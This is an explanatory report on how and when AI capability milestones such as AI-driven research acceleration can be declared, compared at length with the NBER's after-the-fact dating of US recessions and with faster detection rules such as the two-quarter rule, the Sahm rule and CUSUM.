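# Real-time and retrospective declaration of AI capability milestones

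## Milestones, their dates and the speed of AI research

An AI capability milestone is a level or rate of AI capability defined in advance so that crossing it will inform or trigger a decision. AI developers write such milestones into their safety policies, and researchers have suggested that governments use them too. AI systems can cross a milestone long before anyone can say so, and the length of the delay depends mostly on the type of milestone.

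Some milestones are apparent as soon as a model reaches them. In April 2026, Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Mythos Preview, including results on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges from four competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of the challenges ten times each, and the model solved every one every time, so its maximum score was clear when the last run finished.

Another milestone, AI doubling the speed at which AI itself improves, can't be observed on a single day. The day after the doubling begins, the newest models are the same as the day before. The next model, some months later, may be better than people expected, but one good model could be luck. Even after several good models in a row, someone still has to work out whether AI was the reason or whether the company had bought more chips.

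The event date is the day AI systems crossed a milestone. The declaration date is the day a responsible body states that they crossed it, and the declaration lag is the time between the two. For a milestone about the speed of progress, the event date is the day the faster progress began, even if the evidence took another year to accumulate. The National Bureau of Economic Research dates US recessions this way, usually announcing the starting month long after it has passed. Declaring too early risks a false alarm, a declaration of a crossing that did not happen.

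### The five parts of the lag

The lag has five parts: waiting for the change to last, collecting data, correcting the data, finding the cause, and deliberating.

The first step is to wait for later models, because a single strong model can lift a trend line and the next can bring it back down. When Anthropic's capability trend steepened with Mythos Preview, the company wrote that it did not know whether later models would stay on the steeper line. Collecting data is slow because the main evidence of a company's pace is its new models, which arrive months apart. Anthropic's trend line rests on few points because it includes only models that improved on the previous best.

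Early test results and impressions of a model may also need correcting. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) even when they could take in a million, so it reran an older model's tests to check whether the scores changed. Cybench also needed correcting, because Anthropic found grading errors that had counted successful solutions as failures. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff credited it with several major research contributions. When they followed up, each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind.

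Finding the cause means working out why the pace changed. Deliberating means that people weigh the evidence and commit to a conclusion. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

The five parts overlap, so their lengths do not simply add up. Data come in during the waiting, and a careful organisation starts asking about causes before the trend is certain. More staff and better records speed up collecting, correcting and deliberating, but an organisation can shorten the waiting only by settling for less evidence and accepting more false alarms.

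### Level, rate and cause

A level milestone concerns what a model can do, so in principle one measurement on one day is enough to show whether it has been reached. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" this way: a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each doing the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't require a waiting period.

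In practice the right measurement may not exist. Anthropic had used automated research tasks to show that earlier models fell short, but Mythos Preview beat the top human scores on them, so they could no longer serve that purpose. The company relied mainly on daily experience with the model to conclude that it could not replace senior researchers, and admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to explain. A milestone defined by a level of capability can therefore also have a long lag, though the lag comes from deliberation.

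Some milestones concern how fast AI capability grows. Measuring that speed requires capability measurements from two different dates. Showing that the speed has changed requires measurements over two periods, one before the change and one after, each long enough that ordinary variation between successive models does not obscure the difference.

One common measure of speed is growth in effective compute. The effective compute gained between two models is the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up computing power to match the better model with the older methods. These gains multiply, so doubling the speed of progress squares the yearly growth factor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A year at double speed contains two ordinary years of progress,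 so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

For a survey of forecasters, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defined a threefold acceleration as some two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If progress jumped suddenly from its average pace over those six years to exactly three times that pace, the condition would be met two years later. A larger jump would meet it sooner, because the two-year window could then include some months at the old pace. At five times the old pace, it would take one year, since five years' worth of progress plus one year at the old pace makes six. At nine times the old pace, it would take six months. This delay is part of the definition, so better measurement would not remove it.

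The survey gives some reason to doubt that a milestone of level, which is quicker to check, can stand in for a milestone of rate. METR asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on general forecasting questions, how likely the threefold acceleration was. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems were beating human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, and the specialists' to only 20.5%. These numbers are only suggestive, because the survey was a pilot with eighteen people. Still, both groups thought that even if AI reached that level, the acceleration would probably not follow by 2029.

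A milestone of cause adds that AI is the reason for the change. Testing this means comparing a company's progress with what it would have achieved over the same months without AI help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic points out that headcount, tools and compute all affect a laboratory's pace, so any of them could trigger a threshold based on pace alone. Anthropic mainly uses overall pace to rule out acceleration by AI, reasoning that if capabilities are not accelerating, AI is probably not accelerating them. This inference is reasonable but can fail, because slower growth in compute could hide a rising contribution from AI.

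When the pace does pick up, researchers still have to work out why. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview and concluded that human research explained the steeper trend. It conceded that the interviews were its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least show to the public. Interviews also cannot remove a further delay, because a new model's effect on the speed of research shows up in later models. The trend leading up to a model therefore reflects the help its predecessors gave. People can collect evidence about causes early, but they cannot finish explaining a speedup until they have established that it happened. A milestone of cause thus takes longer to establish than a milestone of rate, which in turn takes longer than a milestone of level.

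### Automation, uplift and the progress multiplier

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI systems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide that work into generating ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can automate any of these stages to any degree. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, breaks the work into more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement, and acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

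AI can automate much of one kind of task while its effect on the overall speed of research remains unclear. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. That increase does not establish that research became five times as fast, or even twice as fast.

Productivity uplift is how many times more a researcher produces with AI help than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities advance with AI help than without it. The two are easy to confuse. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reworded its policy after readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean either one. The company meant the rate at which capabilities advance.

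A small calculation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how far apart they can be. Suppose AI help is worth as much as having every employee work at four times the speed, so the uplift is 4. Research also uses compute for experiments, and the amount of compute has not changed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that the speed of research grows with labour to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. Four to the power 0.55 is about 2.15, so algorithms improve a little over twice as fast. But better algorithms supply only about two-thirds of AI progress on Redwood Research's estimate, and the remaining third comes from larger training runs, which carry on at the old pace:

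(2/3 × 2.15) + (1/3 × 1) ≈ 1.77

Redwood Research rounds this to 1.75. A fourfold uplift therefore gives a progress multiplier below 2, and a true doubling would take an uplift of about 5.3. (Kokotajlo and Lifland use the phrase "AI R&D progress multiplier" for algorithms alone, which in this example would be 2.15.)

The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and the multiplier depends heavily on it. Redwood Research finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible. At 0.3, the same fourfold uplift gives a multiplier of about 1.3, while at 0.7 it gives about 2.1, which would mean the doubling has already happened.

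Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if AI sped up coding about a hundredfold, algorithms would improve only about five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

The fourfold figure has some empirical support. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview and found an average reported uplift of around 4, from which it too derived a progress multiplier below 2. It added that doubling progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, a claim Redwood Research finds very hard to believe. Part of the difficulty is that "uplift" has several meanings. An employee may report that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, when some of those tasks were worth doing only because AI made them quick. For uplift in the strict sense of everyone working faster at everything,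 Redwood Research guessed with low confidence that Anthropic's figure was about 1.55, which gives a progress multiplier of about 1.2 under the same formula.

The progress multiplier matters so much because a higher multiplier might lead to a still higher one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a possible loop in which AI systems that can do all of AI research build better AI systems, which then do the research better still. Software-driven acceleration is progress that speeds up in this way, through better algorithms and training methods, without a matching rise in computing hardware. Whether it would happen is disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates three conditions that people often conflate: AI may be able to do the research at the same cost as humans, companies may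 actually hand the research over to it, and progress may then accelerate with no growth in other inputs. None of these guarantees the next, since regulation or slow adoption can keep humans in their jobs, and new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

### Two instruments

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems, into a single score. It uses a statistical method called item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale by finding the values that best fit all the results together. A model does not have to take every test, but its score has a wider margin of error if it has taken few. Anthropic computes its own version of the index with mostly internal benchmarks. It found that most of the benchmarks it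 used were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain. The score also changed with the choice of benchmarks.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon will be shorter. Unlike the ECI, the time horizon has a unit that a non-specialist can picture. But Epoch AI objects that the tasks leave out much of what researchers do, such as running five projects at once without a clear criterion of success.

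Both instruments measure level, so an analyst has to compare scores across models and dates to get a rate. Neither score identifies a cause. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, classifies benchmarks as leading indicators, which move before the milestone is crossed, because a model can do a task before a company delegates it. Records of how companies use AI in their own research are lagging indicators. They reflect real work but confirm a change only after it has happened.

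### Why the date matters

Safety policies give companies extra duties when a model crosses a capability threshold. Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy said that if a model crossed the threshold for automated AI research, the company had to describe the main risks of that model pursuing its own goals and explain what it had done about them. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that a crossing was getting harder to rule out with confidence. The current version of the policy ties a longer list of plans to its threshold, including ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work and risk reports that outsiders review.

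Governments may come to use similar triggers. Chan and colleagues list decisions policymakers could face, such as what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and how to set regulatory thresholds that fit the actual pace of automation. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe thought AI research could accelerate enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them.

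If a company declares a milestone before reaching it, it adopts security measures and restrictions that it does not yet need, and people will find its next declaration harder to believe. A late declaration delays the duties that come with the milestone, and the delay matters more when progress is fast. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, a twelve-month delay allows as much progress before the duties begin as two years did before.

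## How the NBER dates recessions after the fact

The US government has no recession list of its own and uses the dates set by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit research organisation. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the organisation published its first dates in 1929, and the Commerce Department began printing them in a monthly bulletin in 1961. Since 1978 the NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee, made up of academic economists, has chosen the dates.

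The committee dates peaks and troughs. A peak is the month in which economic activity stops rising and begins a significant decline, and a trough is the month in which it stops falling and begins a sustained rise. A recession runs from a peak to the next trough, so it is a period of falling activity rather than low activity. After the trough of June 2009, payroll jobs did not pass their earlier peak until May 2014, but the committee counts that whole period as expansion.

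Growth changes sign at a peak or a trough, so the committee needs data from both sides of the turning point. The search for a cause is one of the five parts of the declaration lag, and the committee can skip it, but its lags have still ranged from four to 21 months.

### Six monthly series

The committee mainly uses six monthly series. Two measure employment, one through a survey of employers (payroll employment) and the other through a survey of households. Real personal income less transfers measures people's income after inflation, excluding government benefits because these do not come from production. Real personal consumption expenditures measure what people spend. The last two, industrial production and the real sales of manufacturers and traders, mostly cover goods, so the committee gives them less weight than the economy-wide measures. It also consults gross domestic product (GDP)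 and gross domestic income, which adds up the incomes that production generates and should in theory equal GDP. Both are broader than any monthly series, but the government publishes them only quarterly.

*Business Cycle Dating*, the NBER's current description of its method, states that personal income and payroll employment have had the most weight in recent decades, but that there is no fixed rule for choosing or weighting the measures.

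The committee explains each decision in a dated public announcement. The weight it gives to different indicators has changed enough that one decision would have been hard to predict from the last. In the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement November 26, 2001*, the committee gave GDP relatively little weight because it is quarterly and prone to large revisions. In the announcement of July 17, 2003, which had to explain how a recession could have ended while employment was still falling, the committee described GDP as the single best measure of activity. By the announcement of December 1, 2008, the GDP figures were inconclusive, and the committee relied on the monthly series.

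Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, who set out the NBER's method in 1946, did not fix the weight given to each economic series. They argued that researchers could not simply take the middle of the months in which the various series turned, because some series usually turn early, others turn late, and others are erratic. *NBER Business Cycle Dating* (Romer and Romer 2019), a history by two members of the committee, shows that the list of preferred series has changed many times since then.

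Government agencies also revise most of these figures after publishing them, sometimes by a lot. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports that an annual revision lowered US industrial production, relative to January 2025, by about 1.4 percentage points. It also reports that a new estimate of annualized GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 0.9 percentage points higher than the previous one. The committee waits partly so that it can see such revisions before it picks a month.

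### Deciding that a recession has happened

The NBER defines a recession as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Its three criteria are depth, diffusion (how widely the fall spreads) and duration. An episode must meet each criterion to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another. The NBER's dating committee sets no numerical minimum for any of them and instead compares each episode with earlier recessions.

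In November 2001, the NBER committee compared that year's downturn with the previous six recessions, in which employment had fallen by an average of 1.1% and industrial production by an average of 4.6%. By October 2001, employment was down by about 0.7% and industrial production by close to 6%. The committee then asked whether the episode would count as a recession even if the economy turned around immediately after the latest data. If it would, the committee's practice is to choose the month of the peak, and otherwise it waits. The committee had been unsure until it saw the October figures, the first to reflect the attacks of September 11, and then concluded that the fall was large enough.

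Much of the lag comes from the committee waiting until a decline is large enough to count as a recession whatever happens next. In the autumn of 2001, it could not declare a recession until the decline since March had reached that size. A mild recession takes longer to reach that point than a severe one, and faster or more accurate statistics would not make it deepen any sooner.

Similarly, the committee waits to announce a trough until the recovery has gone far enough that any new downturn would be a separate recession and not a continuation of the old one.

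Sometimes the committee meets and decides to keep waiting. On December 21, 1990, it announced that output and employment were falling and that it would probably place the peak between June and September of that year, but that many of the data were still preliminary. Four months later, it officially dated the peak to July 1990.

### Choosing the month

Even when the committee is sure that a recession has happened, the economic series rarely peak in the same month. Real sales peaked seven months before March 2001 and industrial production six months before, while real personal income had not peaked. The committee chose March as the start of the recession because total employment had kept rising until then, as growth in the rest of the economy more than offset the decline in manufacturing.

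If activity is roughly flat around a turning point, the committee picks the end of the flat stretch. It also discounts temporary disturbances such as strikes. It found the trough of 2001 largely by elimination. GDP grew strongly in the fourth quarter of that year, which made a trough in December or later implausible. Monthly GDP and sales were lowest in September, but the committee attributed part of that to the September 11 attacks, and income, employment and industrial production were all lower in October and November. The committee chose November over October because industrial production and sales fell sharply between the two months and employment fell moderately.

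The trough of 2009 was harder to date. Of the ten monthly indicators listed in the committee's announcement of September 20, 2010, five reached their low in June 2009, one in July, two in October and two in December. Most indicators had turned up when the committee met in April 2010, but it announced on April 12 that a decision would be premature because many of the figures were preliminary. It then waited for the government's revisions of July and August, which gave a clearer picture of GDP and gross domestic income during 2009, and settled on June.

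### Twelve turning points

The committee has announced six peaks and six troughs, all since 1980. The table gives the NBER's own dates and lags, with one recession per row.

| Peak | Announced | Lag (months) | Trough | Announced | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 3, 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 8, 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | January 6, 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | July 8, 1983 | 8 |
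| July 1990 | April 25, 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | December 22, 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | November 26, 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | July 17, 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | December 1, 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | September 20, 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | June 8, 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | July 19, 2021 | 15 |
| **Average** | | **7.3** | | | **15.2** |

The committee has taken about twice as long to announce troughs as peaks. One reason is that employment can keep falling long after output has begun to recover. Payroll employment reached its low 21 months after the November 2001 trough, and was still falling when the committee declared the recession over. The committee had waited until GDP was 3.3% above its previous peak, and it said the decision had been difficult mainly because of the behaviour of employment.

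With lags this long, a short recession can end before the committee announces that it has begun. The recession that began after July 1990 ended in March 1991, but the committee announced its start on April 25, 1991, and still called it the current recession. The two-month recession of 2020 was over by the end of April, and the committee announced its start in June.

In 2001 the committee announced the recession in the same month that it later dated as the trough. CNN Money (2001) reported that President Bush said the declaration added urgency to a stimulus package, which he hoped to sign before Christmas. A stimulus could still have helped, since employment kept falling until 2003, but the declaration was a poor guide to whether the economy was still contracting.

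The NBER announced the start of the 1980 recession one month before it ended. The two longest recessions, those of 1981–82 and 2007–09, were the only ones with much of the recession still to come when the NBER announced their start, with ten and six months left respectively.

Late news of a recovery can mislead too. The committee announced the July 1980 trough on July 8, 1981, but July 1981 turned out to be the next peak, and the economy was about to shrink again. Bill Clinton made the economy's troubles a major theme of his 1992 presidential campaign, according to HeraldNet's *U.S. officially in recession since March*. The recession had ended in March 1991, but the committee did not announce that until December 1992, after he had won.

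### Why February 2020 took four months

In June 2020 the committee had only a few months of data from after the February peak, too few to show a decline of the usual length. But the fall in employment and production was larger than any it had dealt with before, and it had reached the whole economy. In its announcement of June 8, 2020, the committee concluded that the episode was a recession even if it proved briefer than earlier ones. Extreme depth and diffusion made up for a duration that nobody yet knew. The usual question, whether the fall would still count if the economy turned around at once, also had an easy answer. (The economy had in fact turned around already.)

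The month of the peak was also unusually clear, since payroll employment, consumption and personal income had all peaked in February. But the payroll survey counts people on paid furlough as employed, so it overstated how many were working. The committee therefore also looked at the household survey, which does not count them as employed. Both surveys cover the part of the month around the 12th and missed the collapse in late March, so the committee also used new claims for unemployment insurance, which it normally gives little weight. Perhaps the best argument for not fixing the weights in advance is that anyone who had done so in 2019 would probably not have allowed for these problems.

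The only other lag shorter than six months, in 1980, also followed a broad decline. Output was still at a record high in the first quarter of that year. Romer and Romer quote the committee as saying it saw no need to wait for the second-quarter figure because the decline in the monthly series was so widespread.

The NBER committee does not declare the end of a recession any sooner when the recession is severe. According to its announcement of July 19, 2021, all the indicators clearly put the trough in April 2020, 15 months earlier. The committee had waited until the recovery was long and strong enough that a new downturn would count as a new recession. Jeffrey Frankel, a Harvard economist and former committee member, thought in June 2020 that a brief recovery followed by a second slump was all too likely. Frankel (2020) explains in *What Determines when a Recession is a Recession?* that the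 committee prefers to see GDP at or near its previous peak before it decides that a recession has ended. That tends to take longer the further the economy has fallen.

### What the delay buys

The committee has never changed a date it has announced. It says it would do so if it concluded that a date was wrong, and Frankel reports that it has occasionally considered doing so. A stable record lets economists and politicians all work from the same dates, and an economist who uses those dates in a study need not worry that they will change later.

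NBER researchers revised some of their dates before the committee existed. Romer and Romer describe a 1975 review that moved four of the ten turning points between 1948 and 1970, three of them by one month and the other by three. They think these changes probably came from a different choice of series. Patience would not have prevented that, so the 1975 revisions are weak evidence that the committee's patience put an end to such changes.

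An unrevised date can also be wrong, because the true month of a peak can't be looked up and a committee that dislikes revisions will make few of them. Romer and Romer argue that some of the existing dates should be reexamined. They would give statistical methods a larger role, and they suggest defining recessions by how much of the economy's capacity is idle instead of by a fall in activity. The record is better evidence about false alarms than about exact dates, since the committee has not had to withdraw a recession in more than forty years.

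The acceptable delay depends on how the dates are used. Mitchell wanted them for research. To study how prices or inventories behave in a recession, an economist first has to identify the months in which one occurred. A researcher studying decades of data loses almost nothing if the latest date arrives a year late, but a wrong date would distort every study that relied on it. Romer and Romer acknowledge that the dates are less central to research than they used to be, though economists still use them for summary statistics and many charting programs shade the NBER's recessions in grey.

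The committee's dates were never meant as a signal for government action. In 2003, when asked whether a new recession had begun, the committee replied that it does not forecast or comment on current economic activity. Two weeks after the committee announced the December 2007 peak, the Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) told members of Congress that policymakers who hope to soften a recession "cannot wait for an 'official' declaration", because the recession may be over by then.

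### The complaint that the calls come too late

After nearly every announcement, critics complain that it came too late to be useful. The Los Angeles Times, in *A Belated but Accurate Call on the Status of the American Economy*, contrasted the committee with a baseball umpire, who rules on a ball immediately. When the committee declared in July 2021 that the recession had ended in April 2020, the American Action Forum's *The Recession Is Over!!!* (2021) professed relief that the burden had been lifted, even if the recession had ended more than a year earlier.

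Frankel was still a member in September 2010, when the committee announced that the recession had reached its trough in June 2009. In *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim End of Recession*, a post republished by Harvard's Belfer Center, he wrote that people mocked the committee for calling the end of the recession too late or too early, and that some did both. He gave three reasons for the 15-month delay: the indicators disagreed about the month, the data kept changing, and until then a new slump might have counted as part of the old recession. Ten years later he said the committee saw its job as being definitive rather than fastest.

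This is a good defence of the committee, but accepting it means accepting the critics' main point, that anyone who has to act during a recession needs another source. The lag does overstate how long people were unsure. The Congressional Research Service observed that there is often little doubt about a recession well before the announcement, and Frankel wrote that in the spring of 2020 the data showed the same thing as looking out of the window. Early knowledge is much less reliable in a mild recession. In 2001 the committee itself was unsure until it had the figures for October, seven months after the peak. The committee leaves earlier judgments to the many other people who follow the economy in real time, and most other advanced countries use a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP.

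## Rules that call recessions sooner, and their errors

### Two quarters of falling GDP

Under the two-quarter rule, a country is in recession once its real GDP (GDP adjusted for inflation) has fallen for two quarters in a row. If Y(t) is real GDP in quarter t, the condition is

Y(t) < Y(t−1) < Y(t−2)

Anyone with the official figures can apply the two-quarter rule, and Frankel considers its simplicity an advantage. But it saves little time. GDP has to fall for two full quarters, and the government takes about another month to publish its first estimate for the second. If activity peaks in the last month of a quarter, the signal comes seven months later at the earliest, which is about how long the NBER takes on average to announce a peak. In 2020 the rule was slower than the NBER committee, which announced the recession on June 8, when the second-quarter GDP figure was not due until July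 30.

The two-quarter rule can also give a different result when statisticians revise GDP. Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, repeats an example from the economist James Hamilton. In January 2002, the published figures did not clearly show a recession in 2001. By the end of 2002, revised figures showed GDP falling in three successive quarters of 2001. In more recent figures, the quarters of decline are not consecutive, so under the rule there was no recession that year. Yet Frankel points out that nobody questions the NBER's ruling that there was one. Without that recession, the expansion that began in 1991 would have lasted 201 months instead of 120.

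In 2008, the first published GDP figures showed growth at the start of a severe recession. When the NBER announced in December 2008 that activity had peaked a year earlier, official GDP was still higher in both the first and second quarters of 2008 than in the last quarter of 2007. A committee bound by the two-quarter rule could not have dated the start correctly until the Commerce Department published the necessary revision, about a year and a half after the announcement. It could have detected a recession sooner from the steeper fall later in 2008, but it would have dated the start more than half a year too late.

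The rule made the opposite error in 2022, when the first official estimates showed GDP falling in the first and second quarters. The NBER has not dated a peak to that year. One of its standing objections to the rule is that GDP can fall slightly for two quarters without the significant decline that the NBER's definition of a recession requires. Another is that the rule leaves out gross domestic income, which the committee weighs equally with GDP in measuring quarterly output.

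Other countries have had similar trouble. In 2012, British politicians and researchers spoke of a recession that had begun the year before, but revisions in 2013 erased it. In Ireland, Finland and Italy, slight upticks after the financial crisis split one long slump into several short recessions.

A more careful rule can make better use of GDP data. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, smoothed the first-published GDP figures and measured how far GDP had dropped below its recent peak. They built 4,356 versions of this indicator and tried each with 2,500 thresholds. Of these nearly 11 million combinations, 137,457 identified all 12 US recessions between 1947 and 2021 with no false alarms. The two they selected signalled recessions an average of about three months after they began, and gave no signal from 2022 to 2025. One signals a recession when smoothed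 GDP falls only about 0.15% below its recent peak.

With so many combinations and only 12 recessions, some will fit the past by luck. Sikand and Zhang therefore also chose rules using earlier data and tested them on later recessions, and they report that the method broadly worked. The years since 2021 also help test for false alarms, but not for missed recessions, since no recession occurred.

### The Sahm rule

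The Sahm rule uses unemployment instead of GDP. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for sending people stimulus payments. In *The Sahm rule*, she writes that this was always its purpose and that she never expected the indicator to make her a recession expert.

The definition appears in the notes to Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*. Let ū(t) be the average US unemployment rate over month t and the two months before it. The indicator is

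S(t) = ū(t) − min[ū(t−1), ū(t−2), …, ū(t−12)]

and the rule signals the start of a recession when S(t) is at least 0.50 percentage points. In October 2023, for example, the three-month average was 3.83% and the lowest such average of the previous year was 3.5%, so the indicator stood at 0.33 and there was no signal.

According to figures quoted by Michaillat, the Sahm rule has detected recessions an average of 2.7 months after they began, and seven months after at worst. He dates the start of a recession to the month after the peak, and by that count the NBER's average delay is 6.3 months. The Sahm rule is therefore about three and a half months faster on average, although the two averages may not cover the same recessions.

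Part of this speed comes from the data. The unemployment rate is published monthly, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises it only once a year, to update its seasonal adjustments. Unemployment also tends to start rising early. It rose from 4.4% in May 2007 to 5.0% in December 2007, the month of the business-cycle peak, because when an economy grows more slowly than usual, the share of the workforce with jobs can fall before output does. For the same reason, a rise in unemployment does not always mean the economy is shrinking.

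The Sahm rule signaled a recession on August 2, 2024, when the July unemployment figures raised its indicator from 0.43 to 0.53. Sahm, who was live on the radio at the time, told listeners that the rule pointed to a recession but "Sahm says we're not" (Marketplace, 2024). Daniel (2024) also quotes her as unconcerned that a recession was under way.

The unemployment rate rises when employers lay people off, but also when more people start looking for work. In July, before the signal came, Fortune (2024) reported that Sahm thought immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic had increased the supply of workers, so the rule was probably overstating the weakness of the labour market.

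More than two years later, the signal looks like a false alarm. The NBER has never taken longer than 12 months to announce a peak, and it has announced none since the February 2020 peak. Unemployment also has not risen as it does in a recession. Sahm notes that even in the mild recession of 2001 it rose two percentage points from its earlier low. A similar rise from the April 2023 low of 3.4% would have taken it to 5.4%, but it was 4.6% in November 2025, and Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) gives 4% for November 2026. The indicator was back at 0.00 in September 2026, according to Sahm's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*. In the October 2026 version of his paper, Michaillat states that the slowdown of 2023–2024 was not a recession, though many detection rules had signalled one.

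A lower threshold would make the rule faster and less reliable. When the indicator stood at 0.33 in late 2023, Axios' *Why higher U.S. unemployment is a worry* (2023) cited research by Ryan Nunn, Jana Parsons and Jay Shambaugh, which found that readings in that range historically meant a 40% chance that a recession had begun or would begin soon. At those odds, a rule with a threshold of about 0.3 would be wrong more often than right.

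Employ America, a research and advocacy group, objected to treating 0.5 as the line between safety and danger, because rounding alone can push a reading over it. It pointed to an alternative from Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez that converts their indicator into a probability of recession, rising from 0 at 0.3 percentage points to 1 at 0.8. Their indicator, known as the Michez rule, takes the smaller of the rise in unemployment and the fall in job vacancies, so it responds only when both get worse. It detected past recessions an average of 1.2 months, and at most three months, after they began.

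Other economists have looked for groups of workers who lose their jobs early in a downturn. Mint's *How to interpret the pain at the edge of America's labour market* describes a version of the Sahm rule that blends the unemployment rates of Black Americans and of people aged 16 to 24. Apart from the pandemic recession, it had signalled the last few recessions a month or two before the standard rule. It crossed its threshold in August 2025, but the standard rule did not. Mint was sceptical, partly because government layoffs explained some of the rise among Black workers and employers' reluctance to hire explained much of the rise among the young. Overall unemployment was down to 4% by late 2026, so that signal also looks like a false alarm.

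### Models that give a recession probability

Statistical models can combine many figures into a single probability that the economy is in recession. In 2008, Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger published a well-known Markov-switching model, which assumes that the economy is always in one of two states, expansion or recession, and that each state tends to persist from month to month. The figures are usually weaker in recession, but they vary enough in both states that one bad month is little evidence of a recession.

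Suppose that, before the new figures arrive, the probability of a recession is q. If the new figures are L times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, the updated probability is

p = qL / (qL + 1 − q)

Suppose an expansion has a 2% chance of turning into a recession each month, a recession has a 90% chance of continuing, and each new month's weak figures are three times as likely in a recession as in an expansion. If the economy was certainly expanding last month, the probability of a recession rises to 6% after the first weak month, and then to 19%, 40%, 64% and 81%. A government that acts at 50% has to wait for four weak months, or five if it acts at 80%. The first month makes little difference because recessions are rare, so a single weak figure is more likely to be noise.

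These models performed badly in 2008. Michaillat summarises Hamilton's 2011 review of attempts to call recessions in real time. The Chauvet–Piger model, which uses four monthly indicators, and a similar GDP-based model by Chauvet and Hamilton both signalled the recession in January 2009, a month after the NBER had announced it. Another model, based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, put the probability of recession at 50% in April 2007. That had fallen to 0.1% by August 20, 2008, eight months into the recession and shortly before it got much worse.

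Hamilton concluded from this record that early data often look different after revision, and that a model that fits past recessions well may still miss the next one. Michaillat designed an algorithm to address both problems. It uses only unemployment and vacancy data, because these change little after publication, and it evaluates each method of choosing a rule by how well the chosen rules work on episodes that were not used to choose them. He then simulated how the algorithm would have done since 1978, giving it only the data from before each episode.

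The algorithm gives an early warning when the probability rises above zero and a final warning when it reaches 100%. Its early warnings came an average of 5.2 months before the NBER's announcements. Its final warnings came 4.8 months after the start of the recession, compared with 6.3 months for the NBER, so waiting for certainty loses most of the lead. Choosing the rules with the fastest early warnings on past data was the worst method on new episodes.

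The algorithm also had one false alarm, in 2023–2024. Once Michaillat added that episode to the training data, the rule the algorithm had used from 1995 to 2022 no longer qualified, because the algorithm accepts only rules with a perfect record. The replacement rule gave a recession probability of 0% for August 2026, but there has not yet been a recession to test it on.

### What a faster call costs

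The trade-off between speed and false alarms is a standard problem in statistics, where it goes by the name of sequential change detection. An analyst watches a series of measurements and wants to know as soon as possible when the process behind them changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each measurement x, the analyst updates a running total:

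W(t) = max[0, W(t−1) + log(f₁(x) / f₀(x))]

Here f₀(x) is how likely the measurement x is if nothing has changed, and f₁(x) is how likely it is after the change. Evidence for a change raises the total and evidence against it lowers the total, but never below zero. The analyst raises the alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

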